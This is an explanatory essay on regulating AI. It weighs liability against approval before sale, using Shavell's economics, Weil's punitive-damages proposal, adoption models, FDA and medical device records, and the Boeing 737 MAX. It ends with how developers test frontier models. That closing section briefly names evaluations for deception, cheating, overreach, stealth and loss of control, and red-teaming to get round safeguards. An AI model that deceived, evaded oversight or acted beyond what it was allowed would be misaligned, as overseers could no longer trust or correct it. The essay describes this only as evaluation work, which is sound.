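Companies have more reason to learn from their failures if they have to pay for the damage, and liability is the usual way to make them pay. It seems to suit a new technology because products don't need approval before release. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh that harm against the cost of prevention, and will test a product whenever the test is worth its cost. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this reasoning fails.

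### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

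A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), sets out the logic mathematically. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the total cost, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. But a firm that faces only liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, y. If a firm could cause $1 billion of harm, has $400 million in assets, and expects victims to sue half the time, it will take the care appropriate to a harm of $200 million.

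Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

Firms, including AI developers, usually know their own products best, which favours liability. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. They still want regulation, because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They propose starting with broad principles and having regulators judge whether each company's practices are good enough, which takes less knowledge than writing detailed rules. Approval regulation also reduces the regulator's lack of information, by making the developer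 produce the evidence. Sometimes the government knows more than the developer, as when an intelligence agency has learned which groups want biological weapons. If a model has abilities that nobody has discovered, the developer knows no more about them than the regulator does.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they have done "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms can be judgment-proof too. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 facing lawsuits. By 2019, the trust that took over its debts to victims was paying successful claimants 5.1 per cent of the value of their claims. Shavell (2005) argues that people who could not pay in full also take up risky activities too often, and considers requiring them to hold enough assets or insurance. The largest AI developers could pay for most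 ordinary accidents, but a start-up that adapts an open-weight model might be unable to, and no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people.

Victims may not sue if the harm is widely spread or hard to trace. The simple correction in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) is to divide the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If victims win compensation for one harm in four, courts should award four times the harm. But this only works if somebody sues. The patients whom the biased health-risk score passed over never knew they had a reason to sue. Someone attacked by a criminal using an open-weight model may never find out which model it was.

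Liability saves administrative costs because courts get involved only after harm, while an approval authority has to examine safe products too. However, Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other costs of lawsuits come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. For AI, which approach costs less to administer depends on what the authority has to examine. Few companies train frontier models, so examining each new model would take a modest staff, but examining every product that other firms build with them would not be practical.

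Shavell concluded that governments had broadly made sensible choices, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability is enough for a faulty translation tool, because victims can identify the seller and the seller can pay, but it is poorly suited to a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

Governments can also use both, which is usually the best choice in the 1983 model. Fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms take more precautions than the regulator requires, so the regulator can set a lower minimum and burden the safer firms less. Liability adds nothing if lawsuits are so unlikely, or firms' assets so small, that no firm would go beyond the minimum.

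Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that regulation can encourage innovation, although people often assume it discourages innovation more than liability does. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm cannot be sure of winning a lawsuit and may stay out of a useful business. A safety standard set in advance gives the firm more certainty if meeting it reduces or removes the firm's liability. The threat of lawsuits seems to affect innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent when it looked as if product liability might widen.

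### When a test is worth its cost

To weigh the costs and benefits of testing, suppose a new product brings society a benefit of 100 but has a 0.05 probability of a flaw that will also cause harm H. Releasing it immediately is worth 100 − 0.05H on average.

A test costs 8, including the cost of delay. It catches 70 per cent of flawed products and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such products, 950 are sound and 50 are flawed. The test blocks 95 sound products and 35 flawed ones, and releases the other 855 sound products and 15 flawed ones. Since 870 of the 1,000 products reach users, the average benefit is 87, or 79 after subtracting the cost of the test. Testing first is therefore worth 79 − 0.015H.

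| | Release immediately | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm H | 100 − 0.05H | 79 − 0.015H |
| H = 300 | 85 | 74.5 |
| H = 1,000 | 50 | 64 |

Testing gives up 21 and avoids harm of 0.035H, so it wins when H exceeds 600.

The test fee is only 8 of that 21. Blocking sound products costs 9.5, and the remaining 3.5 is the lost benefit of the blocked flawed products. The test wrongly blocks only one sound product in ten, but sound products are so much more common than flawed ones that they make up 95 of the 130 blocked. An authority could therefore be right to keep testing even if developers correctly complain that most of the products it blocks are safe.

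A stricter test usually catches more flawed products but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose the authority tightens its test so that it catches 90 per cent of flawed products and blocks 30 per cent of sound ones. Testing is then worth 59 − 0.005H. If the harm, H, is 1,000, that comes to 54, compared with 64 for the original test. The stricter test is better only when H exceeds 2,000. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on the size of the harm, and a threshold that suits a shopping assistant would be far too lax for a model that could help someone make viruses more dangerous.

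If H is above about 5,270, even using the original test leaves society worse off than if nobody released the product. Passing a test that misses 30 per cent of flawed products cannot justify releasing a product that might cause unlimited harm.

The example overstates the harm of false alarms by assuming that a blocked product is lost for good. In practice, a developer may be able to correct the flaw, or show that there isn't one, and release the product later. A larger problem is that nobody knows the right numbers for a frontier model. Medicine is unusual in that researchers have tried to measure both kinds of error.

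So far the example has counted everyone's costs and benefits, but the firm decides whether to test. Suppose the firm receives the whole benefit of 100 and pays for the test, but bears only a share s of any harm. It will test only if s × H exceeds 600. When the harm is 1,000, a firm that bears less than 60 per cent of it will skip the test. If it expects to pay half, immediate release is worth 75 to the firm and testing is worth 71.5. The firm therefore releases the product untested, which is worth 50 to society, while testing would have been worth 64.

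Shavell's factors can easily bring the firm's share of the harm below the 60 per cent threshold. A firm with assets of 700 and an 80 per cent chance of being sued expects to pay 560 of the 1,000, so it skips the test even though both figures seem fairly high. The threshold is lower if the firm receives less of the benefit, because a false alarm then costs it less. A firm that earned only 50 from the product would test if it bore more than about 41 per cent of the harm. Competition raises the threshold by making delay more expensive.

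### Punitive damages for disasters that no one could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to be liable for more of the harm their systems cause. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, deals directly with the main problem. He is responding to some other scholars who see it as a "gap-filler" until regulators are ready.

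In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.*, Weil argues that current American liability law is inadequate for AI. It generally requires victims to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took too little care. Weil would apply strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was, and compares AI with dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners are already strictly liable. Shavell's work gives an economic reason for the change. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does more of the dangerous activity than it should. Courts also find it hard to include some decisions, such as how a firm does its research, in a standard of care. In an AI case, a court would have to decide how a careful company trains a frontier model, which even experts may not know.

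Strict liability does not solve the problem of disasters too large to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters, and proposes that courts make defendants pay for the risk earlier by awarding punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents.

Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion in compensation afterwards. If the court instead adds $100 million to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected payment rises by $10 million, which gives it reason to spend up to that much to remove the risk. This is similar to Shavell's correction for harms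 that escape lawsuits, except that here the developer would avoid full payment because the damages are too large to collect.

The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. A developer whose model fails for the first time in a catastrophe would never pay. Developers might also work hard to prevent the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the danger would remain without the warnings. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophic risk. The developer should pay large punitive damages if the safeguards that would have prevented the accident also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and little or none otherwise.

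A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true figure in the example were 1 in 10 million, the right addition would be $1 million instead of $100 million, and expert estimates of AI risk can differ by that factor of 100. Liability was supposed to spare the authorities from making this kind of estimate. Weil's proposal moves the task from a regulator before release to a court afterwards, which at least has an accident to study.

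The developer must also be able to pay for the harm. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose adding compulsory liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Before covering a model, an insurer would want to know how dangerous it was and would probably ask for tests. A developer that could not find an insurer could not legally release its model, so this form of liability would still require an insurer's approval before release.

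### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

The product example treats release as a single decision, but people learn about a technology over time. Two economic models that include this learning support opposite conclusions about how quickly society should adopt AI. Neither addresses whether one developer should release one model.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but the longer society goes without one, the less likely it seems.

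In a numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it after a disaster. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows.

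Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the benefits lie mostly in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value, and because the damage grows too. In their example, which discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one.

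That jump occurs because 3.8 per cent is so close to the 4 per cent discount rate, so the 60-year figure illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast for AI. The result also depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on using AI would slow adoption but could not correct the order, whereas separate taxes for each sector could. Governments could also bar the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date, which would not require a different tax for each sector.

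*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a simpler model with two periods. AI is certain to bring a benefit in each period, but it may also do damage larger than the benefit. If it is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds this out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted AI in the first, so the regulator learns nothing if no one adopts it.

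Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, the possible damage is 40, and the chance that AI is harmful is 30 per cent. The expected damage is 12, which leaves an expected loss of 2 in the first period, so a regulator who could learn nothing would never allow adoption. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. The regulator can then withdraw it if it is harmful and otherwise keep it, which gives society a 70 per cent chance of gaining another 10 in the second period. With that period counted at 90 per cent of its value, the expected gain is 6.3, so adopting AI is worth 4.3 overall after subtracting the first-period loss.

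This calculation assumes that the regulator can withdraw AI. Using the same benefit and damage, the table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when the regulator can withdraw AI and when it cannot. In the last column, learning comes from a laboratory instead of from use, and the laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a harmful system before the second period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
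|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use changes how much adoption a regulator allows. An optimistic regulator, which puts the chance that AI is harmful at 20 per cent, becomes more cautious and holds back part of the economy in case it is. A mildly pessimistic one, at 26 per cent, allows some adoption that it would otherwise have refused, because good results would justify wider adoption. If the regulator can test AI in a laboratory, it can wait for the result without exposing anyone.

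The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether society has to use AI to learn about its harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about them over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. Whether adoption can be reversed matters in both models, but irreversibility alone does not produce the disagreement.

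Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A laboratory can check before release whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Gans accepts that tests before sale work for drugs and many physical products, but expects them to miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. A test might show that students can cheat with a chatbot, for example, but not whether they would learn less over several years or find better ways to study. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms Gans thinks are hard to assess without real use.

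Both models also treat learning as easier than it is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge comes with time alone, but people learn little from a real pause unless somebody uses it to run tests. Gans makes the same point, and says that a government that delays AI needs policies to ensure that the learning happens. In Gans's model, widespread use reveals the harm before the next decision. That would not have been true of asbestos, whose harms took decades to appear.

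Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile if early use teaches people how to use it safely. For example, a hospital could try a diagnostic model on one ward and compare the results with those of another. Such an experiment is much less useful for a rare catastrophe, since a harm that occurs once in a million uses will probably not show up in the first thousand.

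## What approval before sale has achieved in medicine and aviation

A company tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and finally as many as a few thousand, and may not sell it until a regulator has judged the results. Regulators must also approve an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it. Both systems have existed for decades, long enough for researchers to study the systems' mistakes.

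### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the human trials. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, explains that the agency has 30 days to review this application and can block or delay a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. It rarely does either, and more often suggests improvements. The trials then go through three phases.

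| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and signs of benefit |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Find out whether the drug helps |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Companies drop some for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be ineffective or unsafe. This makes strict testing easier to justify than in the earlier example of a product with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw. When most candidates are bad, a strict test blocks fewer good ones for each bad one it stops.

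American law requires a drug company to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, from well-controlled trials, which usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. If the results are unclear, the drug stays off the market. By contrast, unclear evidence let asbestos manufacturers keep selling their products for most of a century.

If none of the 3,000 participants in a large trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 1,000 of the first million patients would suffer it. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of side effects after it approves a drug.

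For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful final trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the default would now be one trial, along with supporting evidence such as knowledge of how the drug works. They accept that a second trial helps screen out drugs that pass the first by luck. A drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that companies now understand the biology of their drugs much better and seldom test substances that do nothing.

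How much this matters depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach the final stage and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If half of them work, a single trial passes 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones. If only 100 work, it passes 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. Requiring two successful trials would remove nearly all the useless drugs, but would also block 19 of the 100 working drugs instead of 10.

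The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance makes a similar allowance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work, but could be relaxed where other evidence is strong. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the new policy.

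### Dangerous drugs approved and useful drugs delayed

The FDA approved the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Another FDA official dismissed the figure as the product of a model built on assumptions.

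Heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to blame the painkiller Vioxx for any one of them. An estimate based on voluntary reports to the FDA put deaths from the drug at 1,349, while Graham's lower figure implies about 39,000. Monitoring after release can therefore miss most of the harm when it relies on people to suspect the product.

Critics of the FDA are more concerned about the drugs that patients never received. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work. As Mulligan (2021) summarises in *Peltzman Revisited*, the study found that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Peltzman also found that useless drugs had only a small share of sales before 1962 and no smaller a share afterwards. By his estimate, the law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones and hurt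 consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

The number of new drugs did fall, but the cause is harder to establish. Peltzman used trends from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have reached the market without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that other things changed around the same time. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries, and better safety science had made testing more expensive regardless of what the law required.

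Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain because Britain had similar drug companies but looser regulation. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States. This suggests that the American rules slowed innovation but did not cause the whole decline.

There is also evidence that the old market contained more useless medicine than Peltzman's figures suggest. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had judged nearly a third of about 3,400 products ineffective. Many were combinations or variants of older drugs, which Peltzman left out because he counted only new chemicals.

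The "drug lag" debate of the 1970s was about patients who waited for medicines already on sale abroad. British doctors had several beta blockers, a class of heart drug, years before American doctors, who had none approved to prevent deaths after a heart attack until 1981. The delay probably caused many deaths. But practolol, a beta blocker that critics of the FDA had wanted Americans to have, damaged some British patients' eyes so badly that its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

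Estimates of the harm from the two kinds of error differ widely. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' criticisms of the FDA, includes a 1985 estimate by Dale Gieringer that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. Gieringer warned that the data were uncertain.

A later change in the law provided a better test, when drug companies began paying fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the earlier access to medicines saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. NBER's summary of the work, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, puts the loss from drugs that proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years of life.

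That limit relied on voluntary reports. If Graham's lower estimate for Vioxx is right, patients lost more than 600,000 years of life to that one drug, about twice the largest estimate of the years gained from faster review. The comparison is somewhat unfair to faster review, because a slower review might also have approved Vioxx. Still, one missed hazard in a very popular product can outweigh years of good decisions, so an authority's average accuracy is a poor measure of whether its work is worthwhile.

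Mulligan adds that these totals omit the harm done when people waiting for a treatment to be approved turn instead to remedies that need no approval, as many did before the Covid vaccines arrived. A rule that held back tested AI models could similarly push users towards untested ones.

### Medical devices with full and lighter review

The FDA reviews some medical devices much more thoroughly than others, which might seem to allow a direct test of approval. Before selling a high-risk product such as a pacemaker, the manufacturer needs premarket approval and must show that the device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial. Most moderate-risk products go through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests alone.

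In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, manufacturers had recalled 27.1 per cent of the fully reviewed devices and 10.7 per cent of the others. Allowing for time on the market, the fully reviewed devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled, and 7.3 times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall.

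The fully reviewed devices were riskier to begin with. A pacemaker gets a full review because its failure can kill someone, and it would be riskier than a powered wheelchair under any rules. Some earlier studies had found instead that lightly reviewed devices were up to 12 times as likely to be recalled, but Dubin and colleagues criticise those studies for not properly accounting for how many devices came through each route or how long they had been on sale. Neither result shows what would happen if the same device went through both routes.

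Comparing devices within one route avoids part of this problem. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices whose manufacturers had claimed equivalence to an older product with a serious recall, which the rules allow. These devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as devices based on matched products without one. If regulators check only whether a new product resembles an older one, they can approve a product with the same faults.

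Full review also misses faults. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, examined 193 fully reviewed devices and found that 35 per cent later had a serious recall. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that most of the recalls had causes that existed before approval, such as a faulty design. The main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Devices tested against a concurrent control group had fewer of the most serious recalls, but little else about a device or its evidence predicted recalls.

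### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AI, matching 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through the 510(k) route, with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. More than half of the recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

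Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Many of the products were recent, so the researchers had less chance to see late recalls. Even allowing for this, the problems seem to come early. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with 3.1 per cent in the next two years combined.

Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This is consistent with testing having caught faults but does not prove it, because manufacturers decide which products to test, and the untested ones may have differed in other ways. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the device was cleared, but not for whether it was hardware or only software.

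Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. Among the 903 devices they studied, the recall rate was 7.8 per cent without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent with one. After adjustment, devices whose records did not say whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be large or zero.

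Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone has to notice a fault before a recall can happen, and that is more likely with a widely used product. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but nearly 99 per cent of the recalled units. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A rule that made clinical tests compulsory from a set date would give better evidence, because researchers could compare similar devices from just before and just after that date.

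### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off.

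The FAA treated the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967 and concentrated on what had changed. It also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, which American law allows because the agency has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer knows the design best. But Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

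During development, Boeing made MCAS stronger and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. They also did not require simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived these staff. Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that a crew would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA.

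On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. That December the FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

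The MAX began returning to service in late 2020, with software that compared two sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and banned interference with their work. The reforms focused on certifying designs, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts.

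This shows that an approval can be worth little more than the information behind it. It is a poor argument for having no approval, since Boeing would then have been even freer to make the same mistakes. The damage spread further because regulators abroad had largely relied on the FAA's judgement, and passengers could not tell that part of the certificate depended on Boeing's own assurances.

### What could carry over to AI

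Two papers examine in detail whether the FDA's regulation of drugs and medical devices could be a model for AI. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favours adapting the FDA's approach to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. The Institute wants developers to prove safety at several points, starting before release, and regulators to keep monitoring afterwards. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. They argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that copying the FDA's approach directly would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody knows the full range of possible harms.

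A developer can alter an AI model every few weeks, whereas a pill keeps the same formula after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that its findings expire when their assumptions are no longer true. Medical devices already pose this problem, because manufacturers modify approved products through supplements. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 1 per cent of these supplements are of a type that requires clinical data. Medtronic introduced a thinner wire for its implanted defibrillators through a supplement, and stopped selling it in 2007 because it could fracture inside patients.

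Since 2022, Congress has allowed device makers to submit a plan for future changes along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can update the software within its limits without applying again. This suits a program that reads X-rays, whose developer can say in advance what will change and how to check it. Such a plan would be harder to write for a frontier model, because even the developer may not know what the next round of training will enable it to do.

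The FDA also judges a product for a stated use. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the agency had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices on this basis, so using AI does not prevent a product from being approved. But a general-purpose model has no single use against which to weigh its risks. The same model may help one person write a letter and another attack a computer network. The problem is milder for drugs. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and do so in about a fifth of prescriptions, but a doctor still decides whether each patient should get it. A regulator could approve a model for particular hospital uses and separately check whether it had dangerous abilities, without requiring approval for most everyday uses.

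Trials also need an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a drug has worked. Deaths and heart attacks are clear endpoints, but researchers sometimes use a substitute that they can measure sooner. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death after a heart attack. In a later trial, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo. AI developers have no agreed endpoint for "safe". A model's score on a set of dangerous questions is a substitute, as irregular heartbeats were, and nobody has a trial that can show how well it predicts real harm.

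Phased trials are still one of the more useful practices to borrow from medicine. A developer could give a model to a few testers, then to some customers, and widen access as the results came in. This would work best for harms to users, such as those from bad medical advice. In a drug trial, the volunteers have accepted the risk and usually bear it alone. But someone who misused a model during a limited release could harm thousands of people who had not accepted the risk, so the developer would have to do some of the testing before even the smallest release.

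An AI regulator would probably know much less than the companies, as the FAA did with Boeing. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, which avoid the box-ticking that detailed rules encourage but give a company more room to interpret them in its own favour. They therefore also want close oversight and urgent work to build up the regulator's expertise. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, that oversight should include the right to see unfavourable test results and to question the engineers who produced them. Even *Certified Safe* does not call for approval of frontier models to begin straight away, and sets out groundwork that governments should pursue seriously first.

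## How an AI system is tested and assessed before release

The FDA tells drug companies what kind of trials it expects, whereas AI developers have mostly designed their own tests. But the leading developers now follow similar steps to one another, from listing possible harms to deciding whether to release the system.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harms | Knowledge of how attacks and accidents happen | Specific scenarios to test | Developer |
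| Set thresholds | The scenarios | Levels of ability that call for safeguards | Developer |
| Evaluate capabilities | The model, with good tools and prompts | Scores to compare with the thresholds | Developer, often with hired specialists |
| Red-team the safeguards | The model with its protections on | Ways round them, and the effort each took | Developer and outside attackers |
| Test the model's conduct | Staged situations and training records | Rates of deception, cheating and overreach | Developer |
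| Bring in outside testers | Early access to the model | Findings for the developer, sometimes published | Government institutes and private groups |
| Write the safety case | All the results | An argument that release is safe enough | Developer, sometimes with an outside reviewer |
| Decide | The argument | Release, limited release, delay or cancellation | The company's leaders |

In practice the steps overlap, because developers test early versions during training and rework the model when the results are bad. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows roughly this order for a frontier model the company released in October 2026.

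### Harms and thresholds

"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test. Specialists therefore write threat models, which describe who the attacker is, what that person can already do and where they would get stuck. One might describe a biology graduate who can order supplies but can't get a virus to grow. Evaluators can then check whether the AI helps someone like that grow the virus.

Google's report on Argon covers misuse for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. It also covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system, and whether the model could speed up AI research.

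The developer sets a threshold for each danger. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on an earlier model, defines the company's main thresholds, "critical capability levels", as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. To set them, Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to a severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one for stealth and situational awareness, which roughly means a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances.

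When a model crosses a threshold in a company's safety framework, the company must strengthen its safeguards but can normally still release the model. By contrast, a drug that fails its final trial stays off the market. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, Park reported on the news site Forkast, citing the system card, a safety document that OpenAI published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI launched the model that month, although it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human guidance.

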